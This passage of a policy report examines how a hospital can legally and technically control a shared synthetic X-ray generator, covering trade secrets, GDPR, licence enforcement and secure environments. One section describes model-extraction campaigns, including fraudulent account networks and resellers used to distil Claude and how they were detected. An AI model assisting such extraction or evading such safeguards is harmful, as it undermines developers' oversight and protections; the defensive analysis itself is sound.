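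EU law also covers goods whose design, operation or production benefits significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. The start-up's product might be covered even if it contained none of the generator's weights, although it is uncertain whether downloadable software counts as goods.

Outputs are harder to protect if the hospital lets the public use the generator online. Competitors are normally allowed to study a public product to learn how it works, and distillation looks much the same. But Tishler points to *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A US appeals court held that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though anyone was free to look them up individually. A court might reason the same way about someone who automatically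 requested millions of X-rays, although in May 2026 Tishler knew of no published decision that applied the argument to distillation.

The hospital is in a stronger position if it shares the outputs privately. A folder of synthetic X-rays that it gives the company in confidence can itself be a trade secret. If the engineer takes the folder to the start-up, the hospital doesn't need to prove anything about the weights.

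### When is a generator personal data?

The GDPR applies broadly to organisations that handle personal data, however they obtained the data. If the generator counts as personal data, the start-up has duties under the GDPR even though it never dealt with the hospital.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or obtain such data by querying it. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so anonymity is harder to establish for weights on a public website than for a model that a few people use in a secure room.

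Evidence that a model is anonymous can include how the developer chose and cleaned the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks. It would probably be hard to show that the diffusion model in Dar and colleagues' study is anonymous. It would be easier for a GAN that showed no memorisation, but the hospital would still need to test it for other leaks.

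Two later developments may make the answer depend more on who holds the generator. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data in which codes replace people's names can be personal for an organisation that can link the codes to people and not personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to do so. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data. By this reasoning, a generator could be personal data for the hospital, which has the original scans to compare with the generator's outputs, but not for a start-up that can't link those outputs to anyone.

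### What purpose limitation asks of the recipient

If the generator is personal data, the start-up needs a legal basis for using it, and health data require an additional justification. The start-up should also check whether the hospital trained the generator lawfully. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation also bars uses incompatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data are, what patients would expect, how the use could affect them and what safeguards are in place.

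This test is much looser than the hospital's contract. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with suitable safeguards in place, so another lung-disease study might pass even though the contract allows only one nodule detector. Using the generator to help an insurer assess applicants would be much harder to justify.

Regulators have mostly considered the making of synthetic data, not the later use of the generator. Pilgram and colleagues report that the UK regulator thinks anonymising data will often be compatible with the purpose they were collected for. An organisation that collected data for public-health research, for instance, could very likely use them to make synthetic data for researchers to practise on. Making synthetic data from the same records to profile customers for marketing would be more questionable.

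Patients and regulators are the main enforcers of the GDPR. The hospital can report the start-up, but it usually can't sue over violations of its patients' rights. It may also be reluctant to report the start-up, because regulators would ask why it shared a generator that contained personal data. US health-privacy law is even less useful against the start-up, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and firms that work for them.

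The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, is more specific about purposes. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to use most types of health data. Permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, education and scientific research, and research expressly includes training and testing algorithms for medical devices and AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data for marketing or to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance. Permit holders must work in a secure environment and can take out only non-personal data. The most serious violations can lead to fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

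Under these rules, a company could train its own X-ray generator in the secure environment but could take the model out only if it was not personal data. Once the model was out, the regulation would offer limited protection against third parties, because its purpose limits apply mainly to permit holders. The regulation also lets hospitals continue to share data through private agreements, so it would not automatically govern the hospital's deal with the company.

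### Attaching the purpose to the model

This leaves a gap, because a hospital that successfully anonymises its generator also frees it from the GDPR's purpose limits. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose closing the gap with a rule that applies to models whether or not they contain personal data. They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to detect psychiatric conditions from patients' voices. An insurer obtains the model and runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for cover. This could harm the applicants, who contributed nothing to the research, even though the patients in the training data may suffer no harm.

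Under the proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. The same limit would bind anyone who received the model. A second rule would require developers to find out why a dataset was originally collected before training a model on it, and to stay within that purpose. This would stop people from avoiding the first rule by passing on the anonymised data instead of the model.

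Developers would also have to assess how others might misuse a model. If they identified a high-risk use, they would have to register the model in a public database. They would need a regulator's permission before publishing its weights, and the regulator could require them to offer hosted access instead. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that these limits would support medical research, because patients are more willing to contribute data if they trust that nobody will use it for anything else.

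This would give the hospital a purpose limit that applies to the start-up even if the generator is anonymous, which it currently lacks. But the proposal is not law, and it would be hard to define the purpose at the right level of detail. Doctors take X-rays to diagnose and treat a particular patient. On a strict reading, the hospital couldn't even let the company use a generator trained on those X-rays to develop a commercial nodule detector. If the purpose were as broad as "medical care", an example from Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, the start-up could build almost any medical product.

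Distillation raises another problem because the rule for datasets refers to the purpose for which the data were collected, and the hospital's synthetic X-rays were generated rather than collected. Lawmakers would have to state that outputs inherit the purpose of the original scans. They would also have to decide how far this extends, since a model trained on the outputs can produce data for another model, and so on.

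Enforcement would be difficult too. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR partly because regulators enforce it poorly and organisations judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible. Their system would still depend heavily on developers to assess and register their own models. A public register would help honest firms check what they may do with a generator, but a start-up that knew its generator was stolen would be unlikely to register it.

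## Does the agreement hold when a recipient breaks it?

The hospital's most direct claim is against the company, which signed the agreement. The hospital would still have to show that the contract is valid, that federal copyright law doesn't override the clause it relies on, and that the company did something the clause forbids. It would then need a useful remedy. There is little case law on AI models. Two 2025 lawsuits discussed below raise similar issues, but they concern text used to build an AI product.

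### Who has agreed to the terms?

A signature is good evidence that both sides accepted an agreement. Acceptance is less certain when the terms are on a website, and US courts look at how the site presents them. Henderson and Lemley describe three types of online terms that a federal appeals court distinguished in 2025. With a *clickwrap*, the user has to click to accept the terms, and courts generally enforce it. A *browsewrap* consists of terms somewhere on the site that supposedly bind anyone who visits, and courts generally don't enforce it. A *sign-in-wrap* falls in between, with a notice near the login button saying that anyone who uses the site accepts the terms, but the user doesn't have to agree to them separately.

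Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from its official page now has to click to accept the licence. A hospital that published its generator could require the same, but only for the official copy. People regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and the next user can download the weights without agreeing to anything. In a 2024 case against Bright Data, a firm that collects and sells data from websites, a US court similarly found that Meta's terms did not stop the firm from collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts, because it could do so without logging in.

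The hospital's contract did not bind the start-up with the stolen generator because of a rule lawyers call *privity*. The same rule protects a stranger who downloads a re-uploaded copy. Suppose an employee of the company posts the X-ray generator on a public site under the MIT licence. The employee had no power to grant that licence, but this helps the hospital against a downloader only if the hospital has a right that binds outsiders, such as copyright or a trade secret.

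US courts have occasionally allowed restrictions to follow a particular copy of a program to its later users. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI outputs, because the terms don't accompany the text or image and the developer probably has no property right to attach them to. They also point out that winning against the original recipient may achieve little, because an individual or small firm may have no money to pay damages, and whoever got the model from that recipient can keep using it.

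### Conditions and promises

Open-source developers can often avoid the privity problem by relying on copyright. Their licences give permission to copy a program on conditions, such as keeping the authors' names. Anyone who copies the program without meeting the conditions has no permission, and so may be infringing copyright even if they never agreed to a contract. If the licence makes keeping the names only a promise rather than a condition, someone who breaks that promise has broken a contract but may still have permission to copy.

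The leading US case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into its own product without the credits and notices the licence required. A federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement.

The hospital could also write its main restrictions as conditions, using words such as "provided that". This does no harm, and would help if a court decided that copyright protects the weights. If copyright doesn't protect them, nobody needs a copyright licence to use them and the conditions have no force. Henderson and Lemley think this leaves licences for downloadable models much weaker than the open-source software licences they resemble. The hospital should therefore also make the company promise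 to obey each restriction, since a promise can be enforceable whether or not copyright protects the weights.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

The company might reply that even its promise is unenforceable because of a US doctrine called *preemption*. Congress decides what copyright protects, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract law is state law, so a contract that only forbids copying can be challenged on this ground.

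Most courts ask whether the claim involves an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. The hospital's claim may be preempted even if the weights or synthetic X-rays have no copyright, because preemption usually extends to unprotected material of a type that copyright covers, such as facts in a book. Otherwise, states could restore the protection that Congress left out. Henderson and Lemley expect the same rule to apply to works made by a machine, though they knew of no court that had directly decided this.

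Courts disagree about whether a contract supplies the extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM with a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract restricts only the people who made it while copyright restricts everyone. Many US courts follow this approach, which would help the hospital.

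The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying these transcriptions and showing them in search results, which drew visitors away from its site. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control the copying and reuse of the lyrics, which copyright already governs. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same as a developer trying to stop people from training a new model on its outputs.

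In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further and concluded that enforcing the social media company's terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, a test known as *conflict preemption*. X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts, which X's users owned and had given X only a non-exclusive licence to display. Alsup reasoned that enforcing the terms would give X a power to exclude others that its licence from users didn't include, deny Bright Data the chance to argue fair use, and put material that Congress had left free under X's control.

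Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* warns that this reasoning could threaten any contract that limits the use of data the company neither owns nor exclusively licenses. That could include a hospital's contract, since the hospital probably has no copyright in its patients' X-rays. But the hospital negotiated its contract with one company, while Alsup was concerned with standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He said he was not dealing with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". He also thought that state privacy laws should survive because they serve a different purpose from copyright, and some of the hospital's clauses protect patients.

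Another judge in the same federal district reached a different result in *Reddit v. Anthropic*. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had breached Reddit's user agreement by collecting posts to train its Claude models. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), she found that the ban on collecting posts for commercial use created duties beyond those in copyright law. She also let Reddit continue its claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's contracts with users, because that claim concerned the users' privacy.

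Thompson's ruling is encouraging for data owners, but it established only that copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims. Reddit still has to prove that Anthropic broke the agreement. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Alsup's, and other judges don't have to follow either one. A US hospital could reduce the uncertainty by naming a court in the agreement, preferably one that follows *ProCD*. Charging a fee may help too, because US courts are less likely to find a contract preempted if it includes a promise to pay.

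Preemption in this sense is a US problem. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a website that collected flight prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop a database's owner from restricting its use by contract if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. National contract law still applies, but a European hospital could have a stronger case than a US one.

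### Competing uses and harmful uses

Developers' terms often ban both building competing models and harmful uses such as harassment. Henderson and Lemley expect the first ban to be much harder to enforce in court. Building a competing model usually involves copying outputs or making something new from them, which copyright law regulates. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation, so a court is more likely to find the extra element needed to avoid copyright preemption.

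Competition law can also make the agreement hard to enforce. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a US appeals court refused to let a software company enforce its copyright because the licence barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years. California law voids many agreements not to compete. Judges may also be unsympathetic to a developer that trained its model on other people's data and then tried to stop anyone from training on its own. The hospital would be in a better position because it used its own patients' scans and has no AI business to protect.

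Calling a restriction "responsible use" won't necessarily save it. The image company Midjourney once threatened in its terms to recover its losses from users who infringed somebody else's copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a claim under that clause would be close to the ones that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.*

In the hospital's draft agreement, the ban on identifying patients is probably the safest clause. The ban on successor generators is easier to challenge because it restricts what the company can make from the outputs. The hospital could strengthen it by stating in the contract that a successor might reveal information about patients, and by avoiding any suggestion that the purpose is to keep out competitors. The privacy reason has to be genuine, because a court might doubt it if the hospital readily allowed successor models for a higher fee.

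Where contract law leaves gaps, two other US laws are also unlikely to stop a company from altering model weights it already has with permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets hacking, and for years some courts also applied it to people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so a person who may access a computer system doesn't violate it just by using the system for a forbidden purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts bypassing technical locks, but only those that protect copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has also said that this restriction doesn't cover bypassing a model's safety restrictions, including by fine-tuning.

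### A dispute over "internal research"

Even when a signed contract survives all these objections, the parties can still disagree about what it means. In December 2021, the legal research company Fastcase agreed to supply US court decisions to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold research memos to lawyers. According to LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026), the contract gave the purpose as "internal research purposes". It also barred Alexi from using the data "for commercial purposes" or for any purpose "competitive with Fastcase", and from publishing or distributing it without consent.

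Alexi's original service combined AI with human review. It later launched a subscription product that lets customers ask legal questions in a chat and open the full text of the cases it cites. Fastcase sued in late 2025, alleging that Alexi used the data to train and run this product (Proskauer, 2025).

Fastcase argues that the research stopped being internal once customers began to direct it. Alexi replies that customers never search the database; they type a question, and Alexi's software does the research on Alexi's own systems. It adds that the contract doesn't require a human researcher and that Fastcase knew from the start that Alexi sold AI-generated memos. Alexi argues that the licence would have been useless to it if "commercial purposes" included every paid product. It also says that a Fastcase executive allowed it to display the cases and that nobody at Fastcase objected for years.

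The parties also disagree about Fastcase's motives. The legal software company Clio recently bought Fastcase's parent company. Alexi says that its contract would let anyone who acquired Alexi buy Fastcase's entire archive of cases, and that Clio wanted to remove this option. Fastcase denies this and argues that its reasons for ending the contract don't matter if Alexi broke it.

The case has not yet produced a clear answer. In June 2026, both sides asked the court to decide the contract claims without a trial. Fastcase (2026) argued that the undisputed evidence showed a serious breach, while Alexi's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) described the two companies' services as fundamentally different. Judge Richard Leon scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026, and the court had not decided whether there was a breach when LawSites previewed the hearing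 that week.

Proskauer recommends that parties list the permitted AI uses instead of relying on broad terms such as "research", and that they decide in advance how the contract treats future technology. The hospital's draft does some of this by naming the LN-1 detector. Suppose the company adds a feature to LN-1 that shows doctors synthetic X-rays as teaching examples. The company could argue that the feature is part of the named product. The hospital could reply that the contract allows only the training of LN-1, and the draft supports this reply because the purpose clause names both the product and the activity. The hospital should also require written consent for any exception and object promptly if the company goes beyond the terms. Otherwise the company could make an argument like Alexi's about years of silence.

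### What a court can order

The hospital would probably seek an injunction first, because a court can use one to stop the company from using the generator while the case continues. US courts normally require evidence of harm that money could not repair. A privacy risk to patients fits that requirement better than a lost licence fee, but the hospital would need specific evidence, such as a public download page or outputs that resemble real scans.

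Requests for urgent orders can fail when there is too little evidence of harm. When Fastcase cut off its data, Alexi asked for an emergency order to restore access, saying it would lose customers. The court refused on 18 December 2025, finding the harm "too speculative". LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that the court postponed a decision on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. In the dispute over Jacobsen's model-train software, the trial court refused a preliminary injunction even after he won his appeal, because he had not shown enough actual harm.

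Damages for breach of contract usually compensate the owner for its loss rather than punish the other side. If the company trained a second product on the synthetic X-rays, the hospital might claim the fee it would have charged for that use. But if the hospital has never sold a licence, it would have trouble proving the price. Alexi similarly argues that Fastcase has no evidence of losing a single subscriber. In the *X Corp.* case, the court found that X could not show an injury from the collection of public posts it didn't own. The agreed damages in the hospital's draft avoid some of this difficulty, but they cover only unauthorised transfers. The hospital could add a sum for training an unauthorised product.

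The hospital could also end the contract early. This works best when the recipient needs something new from the owner. Alexi needed daily updates, so Fastcase could put pressure on it by stopping them. The company that received the hospital's X-ray generator already has the weights, so it could keep running the generator after its permission ended, though the hospital could still sue.

The procedure for ending a contract can itself cause a dispute. Fastcase had to give Alexi written notice of a serious breach and 30 days to fix it. Alexi says the letter it received on 27 October 2025 was too vague because it didn't identify the features that Fastcase objected to. Fastcase, which says the letter was clear enough, stopped the updates on 3 December. The hospital's draft does not yet explain how to end the agreement early. It should allow time to fix small errors, such as an incomplete log, but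 not a public leak, which the company can't undo.

Former customers can also come back. Ross Intelligence, the legal research company that lost to Thomson Reuters, shut down in 2021 but now seems to be trying to revive itself. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Clio sued in November 2026 to avoid having to resume supplying Ross with case law. A fixed end date like the hospital's should make such a dispute less likely.

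A court could also order the company to delete the generator, the outputs and any successor models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has obtained similar orders. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face-recognition system and the models built with them.

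These cases are useful precedents because the companies had to give up what they had made from the data as well as the data itself. But the hospital can't bring an FTC case; it can only complain to the agency, which acts to protect consumers and may have little interest in a broken business contract. The hospital's deletion clause gives it a more direct way to ask for the same result. It would still be very hard to check that the company had obeyed, because the company could keep a copy of the weights on a disconnected drive.

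### Takedown notices and the Llama leak

If the weights appear on a public website, the hospital may want them removed before a court can hear the case. The DMCA lets a copyright owner send the site a notice, and the site can protect itself from liability by removing the material promptly. The person who uploaded it can send a counter-notice. The site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

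Meta tried to remove leaked copies of Llama through takedown notices but abandoned the attempt. In February 2023, it began giving the weights of the first version to approved researchers under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted them as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central site. Meta sent notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, but these could not remove the copies that people already had. One of the people who contested a notice was the developer of a GitHub project that helped others download the weights. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. No court decided whether Meta had a copyright in the leaked weights.

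The hospital would face the same uncertainty. In a DMCA notice, it would have to say it believed in good faith that the copy infringed its copyright, and it could be liable for damages if it knowingly made a false claim. It could still ask the site to remove the weights because they are a trade secret or might reveal information about patients. The DMCA procedure doesn't cover such requests, but many sites would probably cooperate. The hospital would do well to prepare the letter before any leak.

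### How often licence terms survive reuse

Lawsuits are rare, so they are poor evidence of whether people usually obey licence terms. Several studies have looked for evidence on public websites instead. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models and then to the applications that use them. They collected information on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. To find applications, they searched Python code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, for the names of 9,112 popular models. They then excluded programs that only mentioned a model in a comment and didn't load it. This left about 136,000 software projects that used 6,999 of the models.

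The researchers compared the licences of the model and the application in 362,424 linked pairs and found a conflict in 128,568 (35.5%). In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as one that restricts harmful uses, and the application had a permissive licence that left out those terms. Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that type. Applications kept non-commercial terms, which are closer to what the hospital wants, in 6.7% of cases.

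The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues treated AI-specific licences as requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code had a different licence. Under two older sets of rules, which don't account properly for AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links had conflicts. There is a good case for the newer rules, because many AI licences do require people to pass on the restrictions. But an application may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from its official page. Its developer hasn't necessarily redistributed the model, and anyone who runs the code may still see the original licence. The true rate of violations could therefore be well below 35.5%.

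The loss of terms also seems to come partly from carelessness, since the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. The rest could not be fixed by choosing another licence. For instance, a developer who builds a commercial application on a non-commercial model has to change the model or get permission.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared licences across 320,065 pairs, each made up of a model and another adapted directly from it. The licence changed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000, and most changes were towards looser terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass on its terms, yet when the licence changed on models adapted from Gemma, the new licence was most often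 Apache 2.0 or MIT.

This is closer to the hospital's worry that someone will fine-tune the generator and upload it again. It suggests that most people who adapt a model keep the licence label, but a substantial minority replace it. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action, but they didn't ask the developers. Some who replaced the label may have had permission, and others may have filled in the wrong one by mistake.

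Developers often fail to meet even easy requirements. The permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and certain notices when they pass the work on. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of these, all three had one of the permissive licences. The researchers searched the files for the full licence text and a copyright notice instead of relying on the label on the page.

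Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Applications did better, with 74.2% including both. But when a model came with both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice. Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use these models may not have the legal permission they think they have. They assume that copyright protects the model, and an application that only downloads a model may not need to include its notice. Even so, because developers so often leave out a one-page licence, a hospital shouldn't expect a long list of restrictions to be passed on reliably with its weights.

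All three studies cover public models, and none examined signed agreements between two organisations. A company that negotiated a contract knows its terms, and the hospital knows whom to sue, so the company will probably take more care than an anonymous developer. Henderson and Lemley add that businesses may obey even a doubtful term because a lawsuit is expensive to win. The studies also compared licences and notices without checking how people used the models, so they would not detect a developer who kept every notice but used a generator for a forbidden purpose.

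## Can others use the generator without holding a copy?

The hospital has much less to enforce if the company never gets the weights in a form it can copy. The hospital could run the generator itself and send the company images on request. It could also let the company's engineers use the generator on computers the hospital controls, or send them encrypted weights that only a protected processor can decrypt. Each option prevents some kinds of misuse, but the company still has to get something useful from the generator, and it can misuse whatever it gets.

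### Hosted access

With hosted access, the weights stay on the hospital's server. The company has an account and a secret key that identifies it. When its engineers need X-rays, their software sends the key and the number of images they want. The server checks that the account is valid and within its limit, draws fresh random numbers, runs the generator and returns the images. It also records who asked, when, and for how many.

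The company can't fine-tune the weights, publish them or pass them to an affiliate unless someone breaks into the server. The server should choose the random numbers itself, because a company that could choose them might search for the ones that reproduce a particular patient's scan. The hospital can close the account on the end date. If it discovers before then that the generator has memorised a patient's X-ray, it can also repair or withdraw the generator for everyone, which it couldn't do with a file it had already given away.

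The hospital pays for the server, its security and someone to fix it when it breaks. A generator with 171 million weights should run on a single graphics card, so the staff will probably cost more than the computing. The company has to wait when the service is down, and it relies on the hospital to adapt the generator to its customers' X-ray machines.

### Copying a generator through its outputs

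Hosted access doesn't stop the company from training a successor model on the images it receives. Security researchers call this *model extraction* when someone does it by querying a model they can't see inside.

A limit on requests slows this down. At 1,000 images a day, the company would need 100 days to collect 100,000. But it might not need that many, since Dar and colleagues trained their X-ray generators on only 10,000 real scans. The detector might need as many images as a successor generator would, and then no limit could allow one and prevent the other. Ay and colleagues consider such limits an established but incomplete defence. The hospital should at least cap the total as well as the daily number, so that a user can't get around the daily limit by waiting.

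Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes extraction on a much larger scale. Anthropic says three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and used the answers to improve their own models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

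A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, often looked harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

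This account comes only from Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic also gave no measurement of how much the answers improved the other models. Still, the case shows that an owner can learn a lot from its logs, though by then Anthropic's model had already given out millions of answers.

The hospital would have fewer clues than Anthropic, because a prompt to Claude often reveals what the user wants, whereas a request to the X-ray generator might contain only a number. The hospital could see from its log that the company took 100,000 images, but not what the company did with them. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. That would be difficult for the hospital, because its legitimate customer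 also wants to train a model on the outputs. However, the hospital can refuse everyone except the company it has a contract with.

### Secure research environments

A secure research environment can keep the generated images inside as well as the weights. In the United Kingdom, these are also known as trusted research environments or secure data environments. The hospital puts the generator on its own computers, blocks ordinary internet access, and approves the project and the people who can work on it. The company's engineers log in remotely, generate X-rays and train their nodule detector there. To take a file out, they place it in a holding area, where hospital staff inspect it and decide whether to release it.

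If the controls work, the company can't keep a folder of X-rays after the end date, sell it, or use it on its own computers for another product. An engineer could still train a successor generator inside the environment, but would have to get it past the inspector to take it out. Someone could also photograph the screen, though collecting a training set that way would take a very long time. The hospital can log the programs people run and the files they open, and can suspend a project with all its material still in place.

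This requires more from both sides than hosted access does. The hospital needs staff who can inspect the results and enough computing power for training. The company has to bring its code into the hospital's system, work with the tools available there and wait for approval before taking anything out. It may also be reluctant to show the hospital how its detector works.

The environment protects data only if it controls what users can download. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the health-privacy campaign group medConfidential, says that UK Biobank's research platform had a function that let users download the full dataset, and that many copies leaked online. A platform like that gives the owner a record of who logged in but doesn't keep the data inside.

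The company's detector is a harder problem because it has to leave before the company can sell it. An inspector can read a table of results and see whether a number describes only one or two patients, but nobody can do that with a file of several million weights. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* explains that trained models carry a higher risk than traditional statistics of encoding personal data and of letting someone re-identify it. DARE UK is a national programme for research environments that handle sensitive data, and GRAIMATTER was a project to work out what these environments should do about trained models.

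GRAIMATTER published *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) after consulting members of the public. According to *GRAIMatter guidelines and resources for AI model access*, its guidance covers open-source tools for measuring disclosure risk, technical and legal controls, and training for staff and researchers. This approach assumes that some models can be released after testing, whereas UK LLC doesn't release any.

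medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues for keeping large models inside. Researchers can test a model where they built it, the group says, and then publish what they learned, for example that a drug helps certain patients more than others. Other people can check and challenge a finding like that, but they can't tell whether a file of several gigabytes contains patient data. This is a reasonable rule for a study that sets out to answer a medical question. It doesn't suit a company that needs a working detector, unless the hospital is willing to host the detector too and run it for the company's customers.

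The company's detector should also be less risky than a model trained directly on patients' scans, because it learns from synthetic ones. The hospital would still have to test it, since the generator might have copied a real scan that the detector then memorised. The inspector would have to check separately whether the detector was for the agreed purpose, because a privacy test wouldn't show that.

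### The dispute over Foresight

People can disagree about a model's purpose even if it never leaves a secure environment, as the case of Foresight shows. This generative model predicts the next event in a patient's medical record, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers from University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment on the records of about 57 million people, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The records included general practitioner (GP) data that NHS England had collected for COVID-19 research.

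The researchers announced the project in May 2025 in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). One of its leaders said he would eventually like to add doctors' notes and the results of blood tests and scans. Within a month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it about this use of GP data. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator. NHS England paused the project and started an internal review.

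Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports NHS England's defence that approved researchers had done the work inside the secure environment, and that staff checked any results before those results left it. NHS England also said that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the data-sharing agreement covering the project.

medConfidential complained to the regulator in July 2025. In medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it pointed out that the GP group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight didn't start until 2023. The agreement was for research on COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that coordinated the research, had its own board for approving new projects under that agreement. medConfidential argued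 that this board had approved Foresight without the independent review that NHS England promises for GP data.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether approval for a broad programme covers every project within it, and partly about whether Foresight was COVID-19 research at all. The publicity mentioned predicting heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses, which sounds much broader. But NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes *following* the pandemic, and COVID-19 can affect people's health long after the infection. medConfidential says the organisations involved edited their web pages to emphasise COVID-19 only after the criticism began.

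The minutes of a data advisory group, published by NHS England (2025), record that it had already told the researchers not to start new projects under the agreement. The regulator's findings are less clear because its report doesn't seem to be public. According to medConfidential, the regulator decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential disputes that conclusion.

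Foresight remained on hold after its researchers published a paper about it in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers say they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, and measured how well the predictions worked. They had not yet asked to take any of the results out when NHS England stopped their access.

The secure environment let NHS England stop the work immediately, and by medConfidential's account NHS England had refused to let the model leave. But the environment didn't prevent the training that doctors objected to, because the researchers had permission to be there. The hospital could reduce this risk by approving each project in writing and publishing a short description of it, so that people can object before training begins. If the hospital wants to allow a new purpose, it should say so openly, as the government did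 in February 2026 when it issued directions that let NHS England use the same GP data for research with patients' consent (NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*).

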